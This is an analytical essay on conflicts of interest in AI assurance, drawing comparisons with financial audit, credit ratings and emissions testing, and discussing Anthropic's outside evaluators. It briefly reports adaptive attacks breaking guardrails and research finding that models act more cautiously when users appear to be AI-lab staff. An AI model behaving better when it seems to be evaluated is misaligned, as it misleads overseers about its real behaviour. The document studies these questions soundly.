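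An assessor that depends on a client's fees has an incentive to find too few faults, but one that also sells the repair, such as a guardrail, gains from finding too many. Once the client has bought the guardrail, the vendor has an incentive to find too few, because any further faults are in its own product. Schulhoff argues that vendors usually test guardrails on a fixed list of old prompts, written to attack other models, which makes the guardrails look better than they are. He and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic instead used adaptive attacks, which change in response to each failure, and broke the defences they tried. These results don't show how often guardrails err in ordinary use.

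The sales story is weak evidence. Schulhoff calls it "somewhat speculative", and he names no vendor or contract in it. He also sells a red-teaming course, a certification exam, private red-teaming and security advice, so he too diagnoses a problem and offers a remedy. His claim that attacks always succeed leaves out how much effort they took. A system that fails on the tenth attempt is less secure than one that fails on the ten-thousandth, and a good red-team report would include the number of attempts.

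There is a reasonable case for buying both the testing and the guardrail from one firm. The firm that found the attacks already has the transcripts it needs to adjust the guardrail. A second firm would have to start again, or the client would have to give it a list of ways to break into the client's chatbot. A single vendor also can't blame another firm's testing when the guardrail fails. The client can check a reported fault by entering the prompts itself, so the vendor can exaggerate a fault's importance much more easily than it can invent one.

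Most of the danger lies in the retest, which is also the cheapest part to buy separately. The bank could buy the first test and the guardrail together, then pay a firm with no ties to the vendor to attack the protected chatbot with new, adaptive attacks. Before signing, it could also ask the vendor to test the guardrail with the vendor's own red-teaming software, which Schulhoff predicts would break it.

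### When reputation keeps an assessor honest

The argument from fees leaves out what an assessor could lose. A certificate is worth buying because other people believe it, so an assessor known to pass everyone could not sell its certificates. If it were caught being lenient to keep one client, it could lose the fees from all of them. Rivals, journalists and disappointed customers also have reasons to look for mistakes. On this view, the client-pays arrangement is fairly safe, and safest when the assessor has many clients.

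A simple condition shows when this works. Let *g* be what the assessor gains by being lenient, *L* the value today of the future fees, net of costs, that it would lose if exposed, and *q* the chance of exposure. Honesty pays when

*q* × *L* > *g*

Suppose an assessor makes a profit of £2 million a year and discounts future money at 10% a year. Its future profits are then worth £20 million today. A client that threatens to leave contributes £50,000 of that annual profit, which is worth £500,000 today. If exposure would destroy the business, honesty is more profitable as long as the chance of exposure is above 2.5%. In a growing market, where the assessor's profits would grow by 5% a year while this client's contribution stayed flat, *L* would double to £40 million and the required chance would halve to 1.25%.

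The condition is harder to meet if the assessor can survive exposure. If it would lose only a fifth of its original £20 million, the chance of exposure must be at least 12.5% to keep it honest. Customers who want a report on file and never read it may not leave even after the assessor is exposed. The incentives also differ for a manager with ten clients, who would lose a tenth of her business if one left. Even if exposure would end her career, the chance of it must be about 10% to keep her honest.

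Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited the energy company Enron, is evidence for both sides. Enron's collapse in 2001 and the criminal case that followed destroyed Andersen within a year, but the risk of losing the whole firm had not made its auditors strict enough. Enron was a small client for the worldwide firm but a very important one for its Houston office.

A lax assessment is probably less likely to be exposed in AI assurance than in financial audit. When a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean audit, the failure is public and investigators can re-examine the accounts. A chatbot's bad answer may reach only one customer, who believes it. If somebody notices the error, the supplier can blame a later model update and the assessor can blame chance. Many assessment reports also stay confidential, and without an agreed testing method it is hard to show that the assessor did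 too little.

The probabilities of getting past each of these obstacles multiply. Suppose an inadequate chatbot has a 30% chance of causing a serious incident while its certificate is current, half of such incidents become public, and investigators trace one in ten of those to a poor assessment. The chance of exposure is then 1.5%, which is too low to keep even the first assessor honest. These figures are invented, but they show how leniency could still be profitable for a firm with a great deal to lose.

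Hundreds of companies had obtained reports through Delve before a leak brought the accusations against it to light. Y Combinator then parted with Delve within three weeks, which was a quick penalty. But leaks are unpredictable, and the risk of one gives an assessor little reason to work more carefully.

### What financial audit shows about fees

Financial audit offers better evidence than AI assurance, because since 2001 American listed companies have had to disclose what they pay their auditors for audits and for other services. Researchers have used these figures to ask whether auditors are lenient with clients that buy a lot of other services from them.

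DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied companies in financial distress. An auditor that doubts whether such a company can survive the coming year should issue a going-concern opinion, which warns investors and may make the company's troubles worse. If fees made auditors lenient, those that earned the most from non-audit services should have issued fewer of these warnings. DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between going-concern opinions and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They argued that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the money.

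Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found the opposite with a different measure. Clients that spent relatively more on non-audit services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of profit that comes from accounting estimates and that a statistical model cannot attribute to the company's ordinary business. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, argued that the accruals result depended on how Frankel and colleagues measured accruals, and found no systematic evidence of a problem after adjusting for company performance.

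These studies compared audits with fees from the same year, but an auditor may also be lenient in the hope of winning future work. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, therefore looked at what clients bought afterwards. They found signs of weaker audits among clients that later bought more non-audit services, in the years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many of those services to the companies they audit. A client could thus have had influence over its auditor even if that year's fees showed no sign of it. However, companies in difficulty may both use aggressive accounting and need more consultants, so the hope of future work may explain less of the pattern.

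The reputation condition could reconcile some of these findings. When a company fails without a going-concern warning, everyone can see that the auditor missed the problem, so exposure is likely. Outsiders can only estimate whether an auditor allowed a generous accounting judgement, and researchers disagree about how. Auditors may therefore be stricter where mistakes are easier to see. Most judgements in AI assurance are, like accounting judgements, hard for outsiders to check. Auditors also face licensing, professional discipline and a long history of lawsuits, so reassuring findings about financial audit may not apply to assessors that face none of these.

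### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic would give outsiders ongoing access to examine its safety practices. In the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators have employee-like access, check that a company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

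The first firm Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Evaluators led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty, are to test models and their safeguards and carry out alignment assessments, which look for models pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) stated that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. The fee cannot be worked out from this figure. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although the company thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Neither source of funding exists yet.

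Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, among Anthropic's customers, so the commercial ties between the two companies run in both directions. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The same announcement listed Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it works extensively with Claude and so has its own reasons to hope that Claude is safe.

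The October announcement added METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Sizov (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»*, a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic encouraged its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues.

That closeness worries Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors with a badge and a desk go for drinks with the staff on Friday and soon find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators would come to share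 the company's outlook without anyone paying them to.

But Chiodo also gave the best argument for letting evaluators in, which is that auditors mainly need access to people. He said an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. An engineer can explain over lunch which test nobody trusts, while a document might never mention it. But the evaluator who hears this has probably also become friends with the engineer, which could bias the evaluation. One way to keep the information and reduce that risk would be to have people who never work in the building interpret the evidence.

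Employee-like access also has a technical drawback. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator with a company account may see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

### METR's money and METR's findings

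The standard argument about fees does not fit METR, which says it relies on donations, including from the Audacious Project (a funding programme housed at TED), individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and several foundations. AI companies have given METR access to models and to tokens, the units in which they sell model use. METR's *Why donate?* describes independent funding as helping to keep its research accurate.

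METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has acknowledged that this does not remove every conflict. She wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. Labs also gave METR free use of their models, sometimes for research unrelated to evaluations. If a company withdrew that access, METR would need other funding for the research.

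Gyges argues that METR is not independent in any useful sense. He quotes METR's own statement that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and notes that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He puts its staff at about 35, against thousands at Anthropic. He also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspects that everyone understood the money would reach METR, but says he cannot prove it. The social ties and the free tokens METR receives are better documented. His most practical objection is that Anthropic can ask METR to leave, which a bank cannot do with its government supervisor.

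METR's published work provides some evidence of how much these ties matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The terms favoured Anthropic, which could veto publication or redact anything, and the reviewers saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

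The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. This is a serious criticism because, if Anthropic would have reported a low risk whether or not the risk was low, its report gives readers little reason to change their minds. Anthropic also left out of the public version some examples that made its monitoring look weaker to the reviewers than the public evidence suggested.

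A captured assessor would have been unlikely to publish all that. Still, METR agreed with the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic's business, as it did in a November review of another part of the risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A friendly assessor would be expected to agree that the risk was low, but so would an honest one if it really was. METR's reasons are more useful than its verdict. If the models are safe because their capabilities are limited, readers know that the verdict may not hold for the next, more capable model.

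METR's other November publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much more private information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. That reason is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Edwards had warned in September that redactions would be "a political and commercial question". Amodei had promised that Anthropic would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

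At least one embarrassing finding was still published. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before, less than two months after its chief executive had called for a slowdown. METR was also free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. The bank has no such protection when its chatbot supplier withholds an unfavorable audit, because nobody tells the bank that the audit took place.

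Sizov reports that under the terms announced in October, Anthropic cannot veto what METR's embedded researchers publish. It can demand redactions only in categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms are better than those of the October review, but they leave the choice of evaluator with Anthropic, and so far METR has not had to tell Anthropic that a model the company was about to sell was too dangerous to release.

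## Credit-rating agencies as a comparison

METR can examine Anthropic without charging a fee because donors cover its costs. Few assessors have donors, so most must charge either the company they assess or the people who rely on the result. Credit-rating agencies have tried both. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds and publish a grade, with AAA being the safest. The issuer, the company or government that sells the bond, corresponds to the chatbot supplier, and investors are the relying parties. Because borrowers eventually repay or default, researchers can check how accurate the grades were.

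### From investors paying to issuers paying

John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, in a printed volume that anyone could buy. No law required investors to consult it, yet Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that his ratings changed bond yields and reduced differences in what market participants knew.

Investors went on paying for ratings for about 60 years. Bush (2022) explains in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that the trouble with this arrangement was free-riding. A subscriber could photocopy a rating and pass it on, and other investors could infer it from the bond's price. If a rating costs £50,000 to produce and is worth £1,000 to each of 200 investors, it is worth producing. But if only 30 of them pay £1,000 and the other 170 read a copy, the agency loses £20,000.

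Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), followed in 1974. Issuers were willing to pay because investors lend on better terms when they are well informed, and everyone could now see the ratings. Issuers also gave the agencies private information, such as budgets and forecasts. By 2011, according to Bush, 99% of outstanding ratings from agencies recognised by American regulators were issued under the issuer-pays model.

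AI assurance has a similar free-rider problem. If one bank paid for a six-week study of a chatbot that 40 banks use, the other 39 would have good reason to wait for the result. Charging the supplier spreads the cost across all its customers, which is an advantage of the client-pays arrangement.

For decades the conflict of interest looked manageable. In 2003 the SEC, the American securities regulator, concluded that issuers' influence had not led to significant conflicts. Most issuers of ordinary bonds needed a rating only occasionally, so an agency could risk annoying one. Structured products changed that. To make one, an investment bank pools thousands of mortgages or other loans and divides the income into slices called tranches. The senior tranche gets paid first, so it can earn an AAA rating even if many of the loans are risky.

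The banks that arranged these deals were repeat customers. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites an SEC sample in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. An agency that refused one of them a AAA rating could lose years of fees. It usually earned nothing from a rating that the bank declined to use, and the bank could adjust the pool of loans until a tranche just qualified. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. From 2007 the agencies had to downgrade large numbers of these securities.

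### How competition can make ratings worse

Bolton and colleagues offer one of several economic explanations for the inflated grades. In their model, an agency sets a fee, studies an investment and shows the issuer its rating, which the issuer can buy or reject. Nobody buys a bad rating, so the agency earns fees only from good ones. If it gives a good rating to an investment it believes is bad, and the investment defaults, investors ignore its later ratings. The agency therefore inflates a rating whenever the fee exceeds the expected cost of exposure. This reputation condition applies to any assessor.

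The fee depends on who is buying the bonds. Sophisticated investors know about the conflict of interest and discount the rating. Trusting investors take it at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay depends little on how the bonds perform. The more trusting investors there are, the more a good rating is worth to the issuer. Bolton and colleagues expect ratings inflation to be worst in booms, when investors are more trusting and fewer defaults expose bad ratings. In AI assurance, a procurement officer who files a SOC 2 report without reading it is in the same position as a trusting investor.

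A second agency adds information, but the issuer can hide whichever opinion it dislikes. If each agency is honest and independently right 80% of the time, a bad bond has a 20% chance of a good rating from one agency and a 36% chance of at least one good rating from two. For a good bond, the chances are 80% and 96%. For a buyer who checks only whether a bond has a good rating, adding the second agency lowers the likelihood ratio of that signal from 4 to about 2.7.

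In the model, two honest agencies serve the market less well than one honest agency. Issuers use the favourable rating to charge prices that trusting investors will pay, and sophisticated investors stay away. This result requires a fairly large share of trusting investors, and it disappears if issuers have to buy ratings from both agencies. Two honest agencies still do better than a single agency that inflates its ratings.

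### When unbiased scores produce a biased result

In an article for the research network CEPR about their 2009 model, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp show that ratings shopping can inflate published ratings even if every agency rates honestly. The issuer can collect several ratings and publish only the best.

Suppose three assessors score the same chatbot, and each score equals the chatbot's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Any two scores differ by an average of 2/√π, or 1.128 points. The three gaps between pairs add up to twice the distance from the lowest score to the highest, so that distance averages 1.5 × 1.128 = 1.69 points. Errors above and below the truth are equally likely, so publishing only the highest score overstates quality by half that distance on average, or about 0.85 standard deviations.

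The next table extends this to other numbers of assessors. Its last column gives the chance that a chatbot whose true quality is one standard deviation below the pass mark will pass at least once.

| Scores obtained | Average overstatement if only the best is published | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations | 40% |
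| 5 | 1.16 standard deviations | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 standard deviations | 82% |

Publishing only the best score does more damage when assessors disagree more. On a scale of 0 to 100, publishing the highest of three scores would overstate a chatbot's quality by less than a point on average if the scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, and by 8.5 points if the standard deviation were 10. Skreta and Veldkamp use this effect to explain why credit ratings went wrong in the 2000s, 30 years after issuers began to pay for them. Agencies gave simple bonds nearly identical ratings, so issuers published all of them, because the extra information made investors more confident and raised the price. Once products became complex enough for the ratings to differ, issuers gained by publishing selectively. They may even have preferred more complex products, which gave them a wider choice of ratings.

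A buyer who knew that the supplier had obtained three scores could subtract 0.85 standard deviations. In practice the buyer sees one report and doesn't know how many others exist. The calculation also assumes that the assessors err independently. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, perhaps because they used some of the same test prompts, the overstatement would fall to 0.60 standard deviations. But shared errors also make agreement between assessors weaker evidence. The rating agencies may all have underestimated how many mortgages would default together, in which case their agreement should not have reassured investors. Agreement between AI assessors is better evidence if they tested the system in different ways.

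Ratings shopping and pressure on the agency can each inflate ratings on its own, so Skreta and Veldkamp warn that fixing only one is unlikely to be enough.

### When reputation stops working

Rating agencies defended themselves by pointing out how much they would lose if investors stopped trusting them. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested this argument in a model and found that it holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

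A rating agency that earns more from complex products has more to gain by inflating their ratings. In a hypothetical example, one agency earns £8 million a year from ordinary bonds and £1 million from honest ratings of complex products, while a second earns £2 million from ordinary bonds and £7 million from complex products. Either could double its income from complex products by giving all of them high ratings, but would lose £90 million in future profits if investors found out. A year of inflated ratings would bring the first agency an extra £1 million, which is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 1.1%. The second would gain £7 million, so inflating its ratings would be worthwhile at any chance below 7.8%.

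In the model by Mathis and colleagues, an agency that depends on complex products first builds a reputation with accurate ratings. Once that reputation is good enough, the agency is certain to inflate ratings to profit from it. They also report that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over the eight years before their study. This rise fits the model, although honest mistakes in the agencies' forecasts could also have caused it.

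A damaged reputation does not always make an agency stricter, either. After a procedural mistake, S&P lost access to much of the market for rating commercial mortgage-backed securities. In *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker compared S&P's later ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same securities and found that S&P had eased its standards. Over the same period, it won back some of the business. Issuers choose the agency, so one that has lost their business can win it back by being lenient.

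### What happened when S&P changed its payer

The staggered switch to issuer-pays created a natural experiment. For about four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both rated many of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began to charge issuers in July 1974, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. The comparison rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that bonds in general became safer, because that should have raised Moody's ratings too.

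The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year, unadjusted for inflation. Jiang and colleagues found that ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or had lower credit quality, where a conflict of interest should matter most.

Higher ratings can still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that after agencies began charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies. Companies that received more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies also later earned higher profits. This suggests that issuers gave S&P private information, some of it favorable.

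Both accounts could be true, since S&P may have learned more about its clients and also rated them more generously. Private information is probably most useful for judging weaker borrowers, so either account could explain their higher ratings. It is harder to explain why favorable information would also be concentrated among the clients who paid the most, unless those clients shared more with the agency.

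### Fitch and the effect of a third agency

Fitch was a small agency until a merger in 1997 and a series of acquisitions. By 2007 it rated about a quarter of the bonds in a typical industry, but it had grown much more in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how competition affected Moody's and S&P's ratings. As competition from Fitch increased, those ratings rose, became less closely related to the yields investors demanded, and got worse at predicting default.

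Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, note an odd pattern in these findings. An individual bond was more likely to have a Fitch rating if Moody's and S&P had rated it relatively low, yet industries with more Fitch ratings had higher ratings overall. The pattern suggests that Moody's and S&P lowered their standards as their profits came under threat. If Fitch had only been giving high ratings to weak companies, the industries with more Fitch ratings should have contained more weak companies and had lower average ratings.

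Later research leaves the size of this effect uncertain. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined it in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found that the result depends on how researchers account for differences between industries, which matters because Fitch did not choose its industries at random. A study of companies in many countries by Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and colleagues, summarised by HKUST (2023), Hung and Wang's university in Hong Kong, supports the original finding. It found that global agencies gave more inflated ratings after their market power declined.

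### An issuer-paid agency that saw trouble sooner

Fraud is a hard test of the issuer-pays model, because a company that falsifies its accounts very much wants its rating agency not to notice. Huang and Wang describe research they did with Pepa Kraft on 177 American cases of accounting fraud between 1999 and 2018. Both S&P, which issuers pay, and the Egan-Jones Rating Company, which investors pay, had rated every company. On average, S&P's first downgrade or other negative action came 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones's.

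The researchers then added each agency's negative actions to a statistical model that already used share prices, analysts' recommendations and other common warning signs. Without them, the model correctly classified 54% of companies as fraudulent or honest. S&P's actions increased correct classifications by 2.5% and reduced missed frauds by 1.8%. Egan-Jones's actions increased correct classifications by 1% but slightly increased missed frauds. These gains are small, and even with S&P's actions included, the model misclassified more than four in ten companies. The lead of three or four months is more useful to an investor.

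Huang and Wang attribute S&P's advantage to its access to the companies it rates. Its analysts sign confidentiality agreements, read budgets and loan contracts, visit sites and meet executives. After the 2008 financial crisis, when American law made rating agencies easier to sue and punish, S&P also became better at detecting fraud, but Egan-Jones did not. S&P is a far larger firm, which could account for part of the difference. By contrast, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite research by Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2012), who found that Moody's reacted more slowly to bad news than Rapid Ratings, a small agency funded by investors' subscriptions.

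For the bank's chatbot, this means an assessor paid by customers could be impartial and still learn less than one paid by the supplier. If the supplier showed its logs only to assessors it had hired, an assessor working for the bank might be limited to typing questions into the chatbot, as any member of the public could.

Payment by investors doesn't guarantee impartiality either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings are biased towards the positions the agency's clients hold, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduced the bias. Mandel (2020) gives the reason in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a defence of issuer-pays for the Progressive Policy Institute. A fund that is about to buy a bond wants a cautious rating, because that lowers the price. Once it owns the bond, it wants the agency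 to be slow to downgrade it. A bank that has launched a chatbot is in much the same position as a fund that already owns the bond, since a bad report might force it to withdraw the product and explain itself to its regulator.

### Who should pay

In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, a rating agency has to work to learn whether a project is sound, and nobody else can see how hard it worked. The best contract therefore ties the agency's fee to how the project turns out, so that the agency earns the most when its rating was right.

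In this model, ratings are more accurate when investors order them than when issuers do, because investors induce the agency to work harder. But investors also order ratings too often, including for projects where the extra information isn't worth its cost. Which arrangement is better overall depends on how good people expect the project to be. Competition lowers fees and therefore effort, so ratings become less accurate even though no agency lies. Ratings are also less accurate for new kinds of security, because agencies have little history to learn from.

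The model leaves out rating shopping and assumes that the issuer knows no more about its project than anyone else, whereas a chatbot supplier usually knows much more about its product. Both simplifications probably make issuer-pays look better than it is, yet issuer-pays still produces larger errors in the model.

Changing who pays may not be enough if an agency has lost the ability to judge risk. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, examined S&P's ratings of subprime securities from July 2007 to June 2009, when almost nobody issued new ones and S&P had no fees to win by inflating its ratings. In April 2008, Lucas and his colleagues at the bank UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds in a widely followed set of indices would lose some of their principal. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 as investment grade, the range that many cautious funds restrict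 themselves to, including 24 as AAA. More bonds eventually defaulted than UBS had predicted.

Lucas concludes that decades of earning money without being good at credit analysis had left S&P bad at it. His evidence shows that removing the prospect of new fees did not quickly produce accurate ratings, but not that incompetence was the only cause. S&P still had clients in other markets, and a mass downgrade would have meant admitting that its original ratings were wrong. AI assessors whose customers only want a document could lose their skills in the same way, or never acquire them.

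### Demand that the law creates

In 1975 the SEC began designating certain agencies as nationally recognised so that regulators could use their ratings in rules on how much capital financial firms had to hold. Similar restrictions barred some funds from buying bonds below a certain grade. Issuers then needed a rating from a recognised agency even if no investor found it informative, and new agencies without the designation struggled to compete.

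Such rules can also lead relying parties to support inflated ratings. An insurer might have to hold £8 million of capital against a £100 million bond rated BBB, but only £2 million if the bond is rated AAA. If capital costs the insurer 10% a year, the higher rating saves it £600,000 a year, however risky the bond is. Lucas argues that this is why issuers could shop for ratings without investors complaining.

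Some evidence suggests that rules that depend on ratings also distort them. According to Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that Moody's was most generous to bonds near the lower edge of investment grade, which regulated firms could not have bought with a worse rating. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than who paid for them did. But regulation alone cannot easily explain why S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's in 1974, when S&P changed who paid for its ratings. Issuer fees and rules that depend on ratings probably make each other's effects worse.

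American regulators have since removed ratings from bank capital rules and some insurance rules, according to Lucas, but they have not abandoned ratings everywhere. Mandel notes that in 2020 the Federal Reserve referred to the major agencies' ratings when it set out which corporate bonds it could buy during the pandemic.

New York's bias-audit law creates demand of this kind, since a covered employer needs an audit even if no applicant ever reads it. A bank would be in a position like the insurer's if a regulator let it hold less capital against AI failures whenever its suppliers had a certificate. The bank would have less reason to ask how strict the certifier was, and a new reason to prefer a supplier whose certifier was easy to satisfy.

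### How well the comparison fits AI

A bond default is a public event with a date, and investors largely agree on what counts as one. Rating agencies must report their records to the SEC every year. If 1% of the bonds with a certain grade normally default within ten years, an investor who finds 30 defaults among 1,000 such bonds knows that something went wrong, even if a recession explains part of it. Mandel used these records to show that mortgage-related securities with higher ratings in 2006 defaulted less often over the next decade. This is evidence that the agencies could rank the securities by risk, but they could have ranked them correctly and still graded all of them too high.

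Nobody can compile a comparable record for AI assessors, because many failures, like the one that cost the bank's customer £900, never come to light. The kind of contract that Kashyap and Kovrijnykh recommend is therefore possible only where someone can measure the outcome. A bank could, for instance, hold back part of an assessor's fee until it had checked a random sample of fraud complaints six months later, but it couldn't do the same for a failure that happens once in a million conversations.

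Credit ratings can be checked against defaults, but investors still learned too late that the ratings of structured products were wrong. Those products were new and had never been through a nationwide fall in house prices. Most AI systems on the market have an even shorter history, so the agencies' record with structured products in the 2000s may be a better guide to AI assurance than their long record with ordinary corporate bonds.

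Rating agencies also share a scale. Their letters differ slightly, but investors can translate one agency's grades into another's and see when two agencies disagree about a bond. Without this common scale, nobody could have shown that S&P's ratings became more generous in 1974. AI assessments have no such scale. An impact ratio of 0.85, a red-team success rate of 3% and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate describe different things, and two red-team reports may rest on different attacks. Certificates for the same standard are easier to compare, but a supplier normally buys only one, so outsiders cannot see whether a second certifier would have refused to issue one.

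This also weakens a defence against generous ratings that works fairly well for bonds. Mandel points out that most bond buyers want ratings from several agencies and demand higher yields on bonds whose only rating looks too generous. A bank choosing a chatbot seldom has a second assessment to compare with the first.

Moody's, S&P and Fitch issued 95.1% of the world's outstanding bond ratings in 2019, according to Bush, while the UK alone has more than 500 firms in AI assurance, and most of the specialists among them are new. An AI supplier therefore has many more assessors to choose from than a bond issuer does, and a new assessor has less reputation to lose. Full assessments are expensive, so few suppliers would buy ten of them, but a supplier can ask ten firms how they would test its chatbot and choose the gentlest. The research on Fitch suggests that this much competition could lower standards.

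Careful newcomers may not displace careless incumbents either. In a model, Jeon and Lovo show that a rather incompetent rating agency can keep control of a market even when anyone may enter it, as long as investors trust the agency to be sincere and agencies cannot charge more for low ratings than for high ones. Buyers of AI assurance who look for a familiar brand would make it easier for a weak incumbent to keep control.

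Most AI assessors depend less on any one client than the rating agencies did, because they have many possible clients. Assessors of the most advanced AI models are the exception, because only a handful of companies develop those models. A private evaluator that specialised in them would have fewer possible clients than the rating agencies had among arrangers of subprime mortgage deals, and losing one contract might put it out of business.

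## Product certification and inspection markets as a comparison

Most AI assurance is closer to an inspection than to a credit rating, which is a forecast. In an inspection, an assessor examines something that exists today and reports whether it meets a requirement. Private firms have long inspected cars, websites, medical devices and factories this way, and researchers or courts have re-examined some of their results.

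### Emissions tests and local competition

In New York State, licensed private garages test cars' emissions systems. From 2007 to 2010 the state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could compete for drivers by being lenient but not by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing a customer costs a garage much more than the test fee, because it also loses income from service and repairs. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost an estimated $2,200 a year, and about half of such income was gross profit.

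Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and adjusted pass rates for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each extra rival was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in the pass rate. Only 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to about one failing car in 80. They estimate that nearby competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

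Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. This makes it less likely that pass rates at other stations rose only because garages cluster where people look after their cars, rather than because of leniency.

Comparing older and newer cars provides better evidence. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but this also resets the indicators that show whether the car's computer has finished checking itself. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 can pass with two of these indicators unset, but newer cars can pass with only one unset, so the trick is harder with newer cars. Additional competitors raised the pass rate of the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Differences in how well owners care for their cars would not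 easily explain a sharp change between model years 2000 and 2001.

New stations responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones did. This is a bad sign for AI assurance, where most specialist firms are new.

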